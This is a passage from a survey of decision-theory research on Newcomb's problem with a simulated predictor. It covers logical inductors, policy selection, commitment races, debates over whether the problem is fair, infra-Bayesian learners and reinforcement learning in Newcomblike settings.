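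A program that assumed every system was consistent until someone refuted it would do equally well on this test. But logical inductors also learn to distrust inconsistent systems. If a program can quickly list such systems, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth system being consistent approaches 0 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

If ZFC is consistent, PA can neither prove nor refute the statement "ZFC is consistent" with no limit on proof length, and the statement's price instead settles strictly between $0 and $1. But an agent in a finite game doesn't need this statement. It can use "if ZFC proves A()=1 within L symbols, then A()=1", where A() halts. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove this by checking the ZFC proofs of up to L symbols and running A(). The prices of these statements therefore also approach $1 over a series of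 such games.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) holds that axioms and computing power "collapse into one" dimension for logical inductors. An inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the outputs of stronger formal systems, so an inductor with more computing power does not lack axioms the way LaVictoire's simulating agent does.

However, nobody can calculate in general how long is enough. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function takes a statement and a margin of error and returns a day after which, if the statement is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of $1. Such a function would let us decide which statements are theorems.

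### Newcomb's problem between two inductors

Demski restates the problem as a series of games, one for each n. In game n, the agent A(n) can run its inductor to day n, while the predictor can run an inductor only to an earlier day, g(n). For example, n could be 1,048,576 and g(n) its square root, 1,024. The predictor uses the price of "A(n)=1" on day g(n) as its forecast, and might fill the box if that price is at least 95 cents.

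This predictor can make mistakes, but if from some game on the agent always one-boxes or always two-boxes, the predictor eventually forecasts every choice correctly. If g(n) is small enough, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor will do.

Suppose the agent runs its inductor to day n, estimates the payoff given each action and takes the action with the higher estimate. By day n, it has in effect repeated the predictor's calculation and knows what the opaque box contains. Like LaVictoire's simulating agent, it therefore expects $1,000 more from two-boxing and takes both boxes, however much the opaque box holds. As these games accumulate, the price of "A(n)=1" falls towards zero, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Trusting stronger axioms doesn't help, because the agent's beliefs about the box are already correct.

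Exploration doesn't help this agent either. Agents like this usually explore, taking a random action in a small share of games, because their estimate for an action they never take can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent explores in 1 percent of games and one-boxes in half of those. The predictor cannot foresee which games these are, so it gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5 percent and leaves the box empty. When the agent does one-box, it gets $0 and concludes that two-boxing is better. *Predictable Exploration* explains that this kind of exploration shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably.

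### Policy selection

*Predictable Exploration* proposed making the decision in two stages, and Demski developed the idea into an algorithm called policy selection. The agent runs its inductor for a short time and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy, a program that takes later beliefs and returns an action. It then runs the inductor to day n and applies the policy:

```
A(n):
  m = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n
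  run the inductor to day m
  for each policy on a list:
    use P_m to estimate the payoff if the agent adopts it
  choose the policy with the highest estimate
    (in rare exploration rounds, choose one at random)
  run the inductor on to day n
  return the action that the chosen policy gives for P_n
```

The list might include one-boxing whatever P_n is, two-boxing whatever P_n is, and taking the action that P_n rates higher. The last policy gives the same result as deciding with the final beliefs.

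The function f could be the logarithm to base 2. For n = 1,048,576, the agent then chooses its policy on day 20, the predictor makes its forecast on day 1,024, and the agent acts on day 1,048,576. If f(n) is far enough below g(n), the agent one-boxes for the following reasons:

1. On day f(n), the inductor is too far from day g(n) to work out the forecast, so the contents of the box are still uncertain.
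2. The predictor has time to repeat the first stage and find out which policy the agent chose. It fills the box if the policy is to one-box, and leaves it empty if the policy is to two-box or to decide by P_n.
3. Exploration has tried each of these policies in earlier games. The predictor could foresee those experiments too, because they also took place in the first stage. The theorem prover eventually outputs their results, and the early prices come to reflect that the one-boxing policy earns about $1,000,000 and the other two about $1,000.
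4. The agent therefore adopts the one-boxing policy. It runs on to day n, learns that the box is full, and still takes only the opaque box.

If the agent and the predictor run the same inductor, the forecast is one of the agent's own later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's early beliefs largely defer to its later ones. Roughly, if we assume that φ will later have a probability above 95 percent, today's probability of φ given that assumption is at least about 95 percent. The agent can therefore, at an early stage, treat a confident forecast of one-boxing as good evidence that it will one-box. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that reasons in PA from trusting PA's proofs in this general way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

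Exploration also helps with a problem Mennen worried about: an agent could be so sure it will one-box that it would take its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms had failed. If the agent tries a two-boxing policy in 1 game in 1,000, its two-boxing is more likely to be an experiment, which the predictor foresees, than a sign of bad axioms. This works only if the exploration rate doesn't fall far below the probability that the inductor still assigns to the predictor being unreliable.

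The proof that the algorithm works in the long run depends on two details. On day 20, n may be too long to appear in any statement the market has priced, so the agent estimates what a policy would earn in an unspecified game x with f(x) = 20. If f rounds down, this covers every game from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The policy can still use the true n when the game is played.

The list of policies must also grow slowly. If the agent compared thousands of policies using inaccurate estimates, the policy with the highest estimate would probably be one it had overrated. With a slowly growing list, a trader can identify the policies near the top and profit by betting that they will do worse than their estimates, which corrects the prices. Demski thinks some rate of growth is probably slow enough, but didn't work it out.

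### What another policy would have earned

Policy selection has the same aim as asymptotic decision theory, an earlier approach that also relies on results for large n. That theory uses an "embedding function", which represents how the payoff depends on the agent placed in the problem, much like Slepnev's function U′. Demski suggests that the early inductor can replace the embedding function because it doesn't yet know the forecast, so it can still treat the contents of the box as dependent on the policy, unlike the inductor on day n. He thinks this handles the simulated predictor correctly without the serious errors that asymptotic decision theory makes in games between agents.

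*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues more generally, in its passage on counterfactuals, that someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare the results. An agent inside the problem is one particular program and lacks this outside view, but it can recover most of it by going back to an earlier stage of its own reasoning. The answer to "what would happen if I chose otherwise?" differs from stage to stage, and Demski sees nothing that marks one answer as correct.

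### Two ways to fill the box

A predictor that assigns probabilities to the agent's choices needs a rule for how much money to put in the opaque box given those probabilities. Let q be the probability that the agent one-boxes, and suppose the predictor estimates q accurately but cannot predict the outcome of the randomisation.

The first predictor fills the box if q is at least 95 percent. The agent then gets $1,000,000 when it one-boxes and $1,001,000 when it two-boxes, an average of

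$1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − q)

which is highest when q is exactly 95 percent. Below 95 percent the box is empty, and the average is only $1,000 × (1 − q).

The second predictor puts q × $1,000,000 in the box. The agent gets that sum whatever it does, plus $1,000 when it two-boxes, so its average is

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q)

Each percentage point of two-boxing adds $10 and costs $10,000, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

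| Probability of one-boxing | Average if the box is full from 95% | Average if the sum is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 96% | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| 95% | $1,000,050 | $950,050 |
| 94% | $60 | $940,060 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the first predictor, Demski has the agent one-box slightly more than 95 percent of the time, which is sensible because the forecast is only approximately right. An agent that one-boxes exactly 95 percent of the time gains an average of $50 over one that always one-boxes, but it loses the million whenever the estimate is slightly too low. It does better on average only if the estimate is too low in fewer than one in 20,000 games.

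The agent also needs a source of randomness that the predictor cannot foresee. It could get this by computing the predictor's probability that it will one-box, and one-boxing exactly when that probability is below 96 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's probability for such a self-referential statement approaches the cutoff, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Over long runs, the share of games in which the agent one-boxes keeps returning to about 96 percent. The predictor's probability eventually stays above 95 percent, so the box is full and the agent averages about $1,000,040.

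With a cutoff of 95 percent, the same method would do very badly. The agent would one-box exactly when the predictor left the box empty, and two-box exactly when it was full. Over a long run in which it one-boxed 95 percent of the time, it would get $0 in those games and $1,001,000 in each of the rest, an average of $50,050 per game. This agent is a probabilistic version of D(), the program that does the opposite of what its predictor predicts.

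### Choosing the early stage

In all these calculations, f(n) lies in a suitable range. The agent must choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible and before it can work out the forecast. Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it offers no principle for finding that range. A slower-growing f protects the agent from more predictors, but makes it rely on cruder beliefs for longer.

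We can learn very little from long-run results about how crude those beliefs are. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to zero on day 23, because the definition allows any finite number of bad days. An agent that chose its policy on that day would choose arbitrarily. If the prices became reliable on day 1,000 and f were the logarithm to base 2, the agent would first use reliable prices in game 2^1000. That number has 302 digits, and no computer could run an inductor for that many days.

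In the comments on Demski's post, Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for simulated predictors at the beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise such problems. Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which the beliefs of day f(f(n)) determine how to use those of day f(n). In the example with a million days, the inductor would then make its first decision on day 4. Martín Soto replied that adding stages gives more protection against learning too much, but also leads to more silly decisions at the start. He thinks no general solution is possible, because it would require already knowing which information the agent should use.

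Sometimes even a very early stage is too late for an agent to choose its policy. Demski imagines a creator who builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never having existed. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it chooses to plant. But if its theorem prover starts with axioms about the agent or data from the agent's senses, the agent may know from the first day that it exists. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that had the forecast among its axioms would face the same difficulty, however small f(n) was.

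The agent also can't change its policy once it has chosen one. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* notes that it would be better to have an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its earlier choice. Demski doubts that this approach will produce such an agent.

### Early beliefs that allow for later ones

Demski and colleagues look for early beliefs that lead the agent to defer to later reasoning when it should, instead of looking for the right f. They note that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", so a commitment based on them may be worthless. They start from counterfactual mugging, a problem with a similar structure to Newcomb's problem. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying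 earns $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10.

In the new version, the coin is biased by an unknown amount, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Whether it should use them depends on how Omega reasons. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay, because the coin is fair on average.

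They generalise this with a standard formula for the expected payoff u given a choice φ, where o ranges over the things the agent might observe:

E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)

An agent can safely decide on the basis of what it has observed if its choice after that observation has almost no effect on the probabilities of the observations or on the payoffs after the other observations. In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes either a full box or an empty one. A policy of one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from about 0 to about 1, so the agent should not treat the contents as fixed.

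For an agent that learns by thinking, it is unclear what counts as an observation. Demski and colleagues propose treating the full list of the agent's beliefs at a given time as the observation. A statement that spells out all those probabilities is far too long for the market to have assigned it a probability by then. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has suggested a modified inductor that also constrains the probabilities of these long statements. Soto proposed the further condition that, to the extent that the agent believes a general statement, it should also believe each instance, however long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would make an updateless agent possible. An earlier attempt by Demski and Soto produced an updateless agent, but "not a very good one".

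### The Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on a problem called Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 5 for staying put and 0 if a troll blows up the bridge, which the troll does exactly when the agent crosses to explore. Suppose the agent's theorem prover shows by day f(n) that crossing yields 0. The agent's best policy is then to stay, so if it crosses, it must be exploring, and crossing does yield 0. The agent can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it concludes that crossing yields 0 and never crosses except to explore. Demski had not checked this proof sketch in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested examining a market in which a trader with 90 percent of the initial wealth favours crossing. Demski replied that such a trader would lose its money as soon as the theorem prover began to show that crossing is bad, at least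 if the price of a proved statement jumps straight to $1.

### The race to commit first

A predictor in Newcomb's problem gains nothing from either choice, so it has no reason to stop the agent from choosing a policy first, but another agent may have a reason. Demski expected in 2017 that games between policy-selecting agents would change dramatically if the agents used different functions f. By 2019 he saw this as a basic flaw, because each agent wants to choose its policy before the other does but also wants to know how the other will respond.

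Such a race could develop in the numbers game, in which both players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10. Suppose one agent chooses its policy on day 1,000 and the other on day 100. The slower agent can work out the faster one's policy before choosing its own. If the faster agent's policy is to write 9, the slower one does best by writing 1. The slower agent would have done better by choosing on day 10, before the other had settled on a policy, but the other could respond by choosing on day 5. In the end, both choose while their beliefs are still arbitrary, and both may write 9 and get nothing.

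Demski argued that the race gives agents less time to make a harder decision, since a whole policy is more complicated than a single action. Agents that choose before looking also can't learn from experience what the other agent tends to do. They could learn by playing many rounds, or by imagining them, but that turns a single game into a repeated one. Repeated games usually have many stable outcomes, including some that are bad for both players, and the agents would still need a way to settle on a good one.

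## Whether the simulating agent makes a mistake

The repairs to the simulating agent are based on the assumption that it makes a mistake when it takes both boxes. Several people who worked on the problem doubt this. Some blame the problem's setup, and others think the agent chooses correctly given what it knows.

### Whether the problem is fair

One reader thought Slepnev's 2011 version was unfair because the predictor has an axiom that the agent's system is consistent, while the agent has no such axiom about the predictor's. Slepnev answered that people make progress by working out what follows from assumptions, and rarely by arguing over them. He said he had taken a long time to understand Newcomb's problem because he kept rejecting its premises, and that number theory had also looked hopelessly abstract until it found a use in cryptography.

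Later work supports Slepnev, because it shows that the missing axiom isn't why the agent loses the million. In the version with oracles, the agent knows that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and it still two-boxes. An agent that reasons in ZFC and has time to simulate a predictor that reasons in PA can even prove that the predictor's axioms are sound, and it also two-boxes.

Another reader thought the problem ill-posed, and not only because it left open what the predictor does without a proof. In this reader's scheme, a decision theory receives a description of the world and a preference among outcomes, and returns a strategy, a rule for what to do after each observation. The world then receives the strategy and produces an outcome:

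DecisionTheory: (World, Preference) → Strategy  
World: Strategy → Outcome

The world may run the strategy any number of times, so a predictor that copies the agent's choice is allowed. But the predictor may not examine the decision theory that produced the strategy. Otherwise, the reader argued, one could take any decision theory, however ridiculous, and invent a problem in which only that theory wins.

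The reader also proposed a test, by which a problem is well-posed if it would make no difference to let the agent rewrite itself after reading the problem and before the world starts to run. The simulating agent's problem fails this test because the agent could run the predictor on the program that always returns 1, see that the box would be full, and turn itself into that program. It would then earn $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

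Nesov replied that only an agent's own preferences can make a fact irrelevant to it, and that building an agent settles how well it will do in every situation, fair or unfair. Slepnev thought the problem was still fair in one sense, because the prediction is logically tied to the decision. He wanted a decision theory that does well on a class of such problems, but he couldn't yet say which class.

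Chris Leong returned to the question in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*. Leong roughly defines a fair problem as one from a class in which an agent should be able to get the best result every time. Leong accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that only the choice matters in the usual version, but thinks the agent's internal workings also matter when the predictor is weak and can follow only fairly simple algorithms.

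Jessica Taylor answered that the problem looks fair if we imagine a long series of games in which the predictor is a logical inductor and the players in each game have enough time to simulate all the earlier ones. If the agent follows a regular policy, the predictor eventually learns it from the record, whatever code implements it, and from then on only the policy affects the payoff.

By this time Slepnev had become more doubtful, and agreed with Leong that the problem doesn't seem fair "in spirit". He had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. He considers the three basically equivalent. The simulated predictor fits none of them, and he had found no such class for ordinary programs. One likely reason is that if the agent and its world share one oracle, neither can compute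 more than the other. LaVictoire had to add a second-level oracle to recreate the difference in computing power.

Wei Dai calls a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem. Dai traces this one to bargaining through the numbers game, in which a human writes 9 and leaves a powerful predictor with $1. Dai believes he invented that game, because he couldn't find it in the work by Slepnev that Soares and Fallenstein cite. Leong replied that reality can be unfair too, since in some games the other players have a reason to get rid of anyone who becomes too rational.

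Dai saw little use in a definition of fairness that excludes a problem some decision theory could solve without doing worse on other problems. If one theory does well on problems like this and badly on the rest, and another does the reverse, a combined theory could have the agent identify which kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it. Leong had the opposite intuition, that an agent that does well on these problems must do badly on others.

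Dai's argument leaves out the time it takes to tell the problems apart. The predictor has to follow that step too, so an agent using the combined theory gets the million only if it recognises the problem early.

### The predictor as a rock

Another defence of the agent accepts the problem but denies that the agent influences what is in the box. In the comments on cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Slepnev listed the simulated predictor among the open problems in decision theory. Nesov replied that the predictor is in effect "a rock", since its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision. On this view, the agent gets only $1,000 because whoever poses the problem has argued, from outside, that the rock must be labelled "two-boxing". Nesov thought the same of the numbers game, where the human is in effect a rock with a 9 on it.

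Drescher granted that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision in the sense that updateless decision theory then used. But he asked whether that is the right sense of "depend" for making decisions, and wrote that the theory's own verdict is not enough reason to think it is.

The right sense is not always visible in a program's inputs, as Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, had explained. Take a payoff program whose only input is the action a:

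```
World(a):
  opaque = $1,000,000 if A2()=1, otherwise $0
  if a=1, return opaque
  if a=2, return opaque + $1,000
```

If only the program's input is considered, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. But if A2() is a copy of the agent's program A() with all the names changed, the agent's choice also determines the value of "opaque", and an agent that notices this one-boxes. Nesov used the term "explicit dependence bias" for trusting the dependence that is written down and overlooking the rest. He gave the same reply to the reader's scheme of worlds and strategies, since no general method can detect every disguised copy of an agent in a world.

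In the discussion with Drescher and Slepnev, Nesov found the same bias in the argument against two-boxing. That argument compares the simulating agent, which gets an empty box, with a simple one-boxer, which gets a full one. The two agents face different problems, and according to Nesov, what an agent earns in one problem doesn't show what another agent should do in a different one.

LaVictoire's simulating agent does face a rock by this standard, because it can prove that the box is empty without assuming anything about its own choice. However, an agent with just as much computing power need not face one. Nesov's later program, which stops at an early proof that one-boxing fills the box, can earn the million from a one-sided predictor that it has time to simulate, whereas a real rock would pay both agents the same.

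A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post asked why an updateless agent wouldn't one-box even after seeing an empty box, just as it pays in counterfactual mugging after losing the toss. Slepnev answered that the agent finds no proof that one-boxing leads to a prediction of one-boxing, and that it doesn't know it will use only a small part of its computing power to search for that proof. He wrote that existing versions of updateless decision theory "have no concept of 'stop thinking'".

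Dai answered Nesov 13 years later that this predictor, unlike a rock, expects two-boxing because it has reasoned about how the agent treats mathematical facts the agent has computed. The human writes 9 because of the same kind of reasoning. Dai thinks the obvious remedy is an agent that doesn't update even on mathematical facts, but how to build one without causing other problems remains an open question.

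By then Nesov preferred a version in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and can use the result however it likes. Whether one program depends on the other then varies with what each chooses to compute. This version drops much of the original objection, because whether something is a rock doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to compute.

### Learning that the predictor is reliable

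Vanessa Kosoy objected on different grounds in a discussion with Demski in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Decision theorists usually give the agent a finished model of its world and ask what it should do. Kosoy thinks this question shouldn't be separated from how the agent learns the model, because a model has meaning only together with a method for learning it. An agent that knows how Omega behaves must have learned this somehow, and learning normally takes a series of events.

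Kosoy argues that any reinforcement learner comes to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. After enough rounds, it believes that taking one box causes the money to appear. This belief is physically false, but it fits everything the learner has observed.

Demski asked what would happen if the predictor were much slower than the agent. He feared that the agent might settle on two-boxing or never settle. While it two-boxes, a model in which one-boxing earns the million looks attractive, but once it one-boxes, it can gain $1,000 more by two-boxing according to a model in which the box stays full either way.

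Kosoy's answer depends on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, a powerful agent can model it completely. The agent then knows that one-boxing for long enough will fill the box, so it one-boxes. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its actions, the agent learns to two-box.

Kosoy was never convinced that a predictor of the latter kind poses a fair problem, and gave a half-serious example of a "predictor" whose entire program is "return DEFECT", with the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." A predictor that is weakened far enough ends up like this one. Demski agreed that the agent shouldn't care about a predictor that weak. But LaVictoire's predictor is stronger, since it fills the box when given the program that always returns 1, while Kosoy's would leave it empty.

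In the discussion, Nesov leaned towards Kosoy's view of fairness and added that a predictor which starts scheming about how to respond to the agent has become just another agent. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the related argument that when a predictor considers what the agent would do in situations that may never arise, decision theory starts to become game theory, and the question resembles that of whether to pay a blackmailer.

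### Discounting and regret

Repeated rounds help only if the agent cares enough about later ones. Demski considered an agent that meets the predictor so rarely and discounts the future so heavily that an extra $1,000 today outweighs everything it could gain next time.

For example, suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing today costs the agent $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box in the next round. If the agent values a dollar a year from now at 87 cents and rounds are 50 years apart, that million is worth about $950 to it today, so it takes both boxes.

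Kosoy thinks this agent is right. By assumption it cares more about the present round than later ones, and an agent with the same preferences would do worse by its own standard if it one-boxed in any round. If the agent could make a commitment that the predictor can see, it would take both boxes now and commit to one-boxing next time.

Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random, but denied that discounting is the real issue. If both sides have each other's source code and think for a while before the first round, the predictor is likely to be right from the start, even though the agent still has much more computing power. A predictable one-boxer would then earn more in the first round, even if it cared little about later rounds. The two-boxer can imagine that strategy and regret not having it, and Demski wanted a definition of regret from which an agent could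 learn to one-box.

He also considered the last such problem an agent will ever face. No later round gives the agent a reason to one-box, and even a weak predictor can foresee this. If everyone knows which round is last, the same reasoning applies to the round before it and each earlier round in turn, so the agent may lose the million many times.

Kosoy replied that one can't sensibly assume both that the agent is far more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor is likely to be right the first time, because such an agent could compute the prediction and defy it. Demski answered that the agent could also choose not to defy it. The agent has no special reason to do so, so the predictor has no reason to expect defiance.

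LaVictoire's second case supports Demski on this point, since its predictor is right about a far more powerful agent in a single round. But that agent can't prove the prediction right, so the case doesn't answer Kosoy's other question of how an agent could know this before any rounds have taken place. Kosoy suggested that the agent might meet many predictors one after another, and would then again learn that one-boxing fills the box.

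Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* defends the standard view among causal decision theorists that being irrational sometimes pays. If so, an agent can regret missing the one-boxer's million without having chosen badly. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can bind itself to one-box before the prediction should do so. But once bound, the agent only carries out a plan and no longer decides anything.

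This distinction between committing and deciding is less clear for Demski's agent, because Demski treats a decision as a process that takes time. The agent can settle on one-boxing early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and keep refining its beliefs afterwards. It commits during the decision, so it needs no earlier opportunity to do so. A causal decision theorist could still reply that the predictor's output is already fixed at that stage. But the agent doesn't yet know that output, and its early reasoning is part of what the predictor examines.

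The agent could learn when to decide early by spending the first part of its thinking time on randomly chosen smaller problems of the same kind. It would treat each as a separate game and might notice that deciding early often gives better results. If it notices too late, Demski concedes, it can probably do no better than two-box. This agent would learn from practice when to decide, whereas an agent that uses policy selection relies on a fixed rule.

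### Kosoy's model of an agent that chooses what to compute

Kosoy found the idea of an early decision reasonable and sketched a model in which an agent learns to make one. The model relies on incomplete hypotheses, each of which describes some regularity in the world. Because these hypotheses leave the rest open, the agent judges each one by the payoff it guarantees in the worst case.

Kosoy illustrates these with XOR blackmail, a problem in which a house may have termites. A blackmailer who can predict the owner sends a demand for money in exactly two situations: the house has termites and the owner won't pay, or it has none and the owner will. Owners who pay therefore always find their house free of termites, although paying does nothing to the termites. Suppose termites appear in 1 percent of rounds and cause $1,000,000 of damage. Two incomplete hypotheses fit everything the owner observes:

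| Hypothesis | What it leaves open | Guaranteed average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Termites appear 1 percent of the time, whatever I do. | How often a demand arrives | −$10,000, by never paying |
| If I pay after a demand, there are no termites. | How often a demand arrives, and what happens without one | −$1,000,000 |

The lower hypothesis guarantees safety only after a demand, and it allows for a world in which no demand ever comes and termites appear every time. This guarantee is too poor to affect what the agent eventually does, and the agent learns not to pay.

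Kosoy applies the same method to the simulated predictor. The agent is a reinforcement learner connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. The predictor already knows the agent's code, and before each round it sees the agent's current state, including any random bits the agent will use. It then simulates the agent and acts on the result. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor can do, in which case the predictor can defect by default.

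Kosoy states the model as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, the agent cooperates by one-boxing and the predictor by filling the box, which gives these payoffs:

| What the agent does in a round | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Runs nothing expensive and one-boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Runs nothing expensive and two-boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| Runs something expensive and one-boxes | Empty by default | $0 |
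| Runs something expensive and two-boxes | Empty by default | $1,000 |

From such rounds the agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis "if I cooperate and don't run programs that need a lot of computing power, the predictor will cooperate too", which guarantees $1,000,000 a round. If the agent has no way to exploit the predictor, no other policy pays more, so the agent learns to one-box without running those programs.

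The agent could also learn the predictor's exact rule, a function that gives the prediction for each state the agent might be in. Kosoy lets the agent observe its own state, so it can apply this function and find out what the box contains. If the prediction is "full", the agent could take both boxes and get $1,001,000, but if it is "empty", the most the agent can get is $1,000. Even this detailed knowledge guarantees only $1,000, because the rule doesn't determine which state the agent will be in, and every round could begin in a state for which the prediction is "empty".

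LaVictoire's simulating agent acts on this kind of detailed knowledge. Kosoy's agent can have the same knowledge, but it follows the cruder hypothesis because that hypothesis guarantees a higher payoff.

The result depends on what the predictor does when it can't predict the agent. If it filled the box in that case, the agent would learn to run one computationally demanding program each round, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. The agent must also be able to consider that running a program might have side effects in the world. Kosoy thinks realistic agents need this anyway, but notes that it has a drawback. And because the agent learns from actual rounds, the model doesn't show how to get the first round right, which is what Demski wanted.

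Kosoy later worked on infra-Bayesianism, a more general theory of incomplete hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian learner generally has guarantees only if one of its hypotheses matches the actual world. This condition fails when the world contains a predictor that models the agent, or just the agent itself, which Kosoy described to AXRP (2021) as too big to fit among its own hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of possible environments. As Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the agent gets at least the guaranteed payoff if the actual environment is in the set.

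In the 2021 interview, Kosoy said that the theory "basically solves" Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar puzzles. In 2019, Kosoy thought that incomplete hypotheses could handle counterfactual mugging only if the agent could commit in advance, and doubted that every sophisticated agent ought to solve it.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner comes to one-box holds for only some predictors. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in settings where rewards depend on both the agent's action and its policy, which is the probability it gives each action. These learners estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

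In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the box is full with probability q. A full box is worth 10 and the other box 5, so the average payoffs are as follows:

| Probability of one-boxing | When it one-boxes | When it two-boxes | Policy as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
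| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Always one-boxing is the best policy. But two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing under every policy, so a learner that compares actions keeps shifting towards two-boxing. As it shifts, the box is full less often and its estimates of the two actions' values both fall, but the gap between them stays at 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its choices come to follow them, any policy it settles on is "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is a best action given that the agent has that policy. In this Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing every time is ratifiable, so that is the only policy the learner can settle on. In some other problems, learners of this kind never settle.

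The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. If it stops trying one, its estimate for that action can stay wrong forever, and it can settle on one-boxing. Bell and colleagues call a policy "weakly ratifiable" if all the actions it uses pay equally well, as is true of any policy that uses only one action. A learner could keep one-boxing and earning 10 because it never finds out that two-boxing would have paid 15 at that moment.

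This is compatible with Kosoy's claim if the predictor foresees the action itself. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem have such a predictor, with some fixed accuracy, and an agent that can't randomise unpredictably. The problem is then an ordinary learning task, and the learner discovers by trying both actions that one-boxing pays more on average. Finnveden expects simple learners to end up doing what evidential decision theory recommends, which is correct in this case too, but not when only the policy is predictable.

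Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems, since a program can act almost at random while anyone who has its source code knows the probabilities. Kosoy had also mentioned a predictor that responds to probabilities, and thought an agent would find the predictor's rule hard to learn from experience. An incomplete hypothesis could probably describe the rule, but would be complex and slow to learn. The theorem is about learners that only keep a value for each action, so it does not cover Kosoy's agent, which compares hypotheses about the world.

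Self-driving cars are an example from outside the laboratory. Suppose a company tests careful driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days, so they treat the car the same every day, and careful driving looks good. Once drivers know that all such cars are careful, they cut in front of them, and the cars' journeys take much longer than the test suggested. Bell and colleagues cite reports that drivers have bullied timid cars in this way.

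A learner avoids the problem if it assigns values to whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners eventually use the policy with the highest average payoff among those they consider. In the table, that policy is always to one-box. They also mention methods that learn to estimate any policy's payoff from its description, though it was unclear in 2021 how practical these would be.
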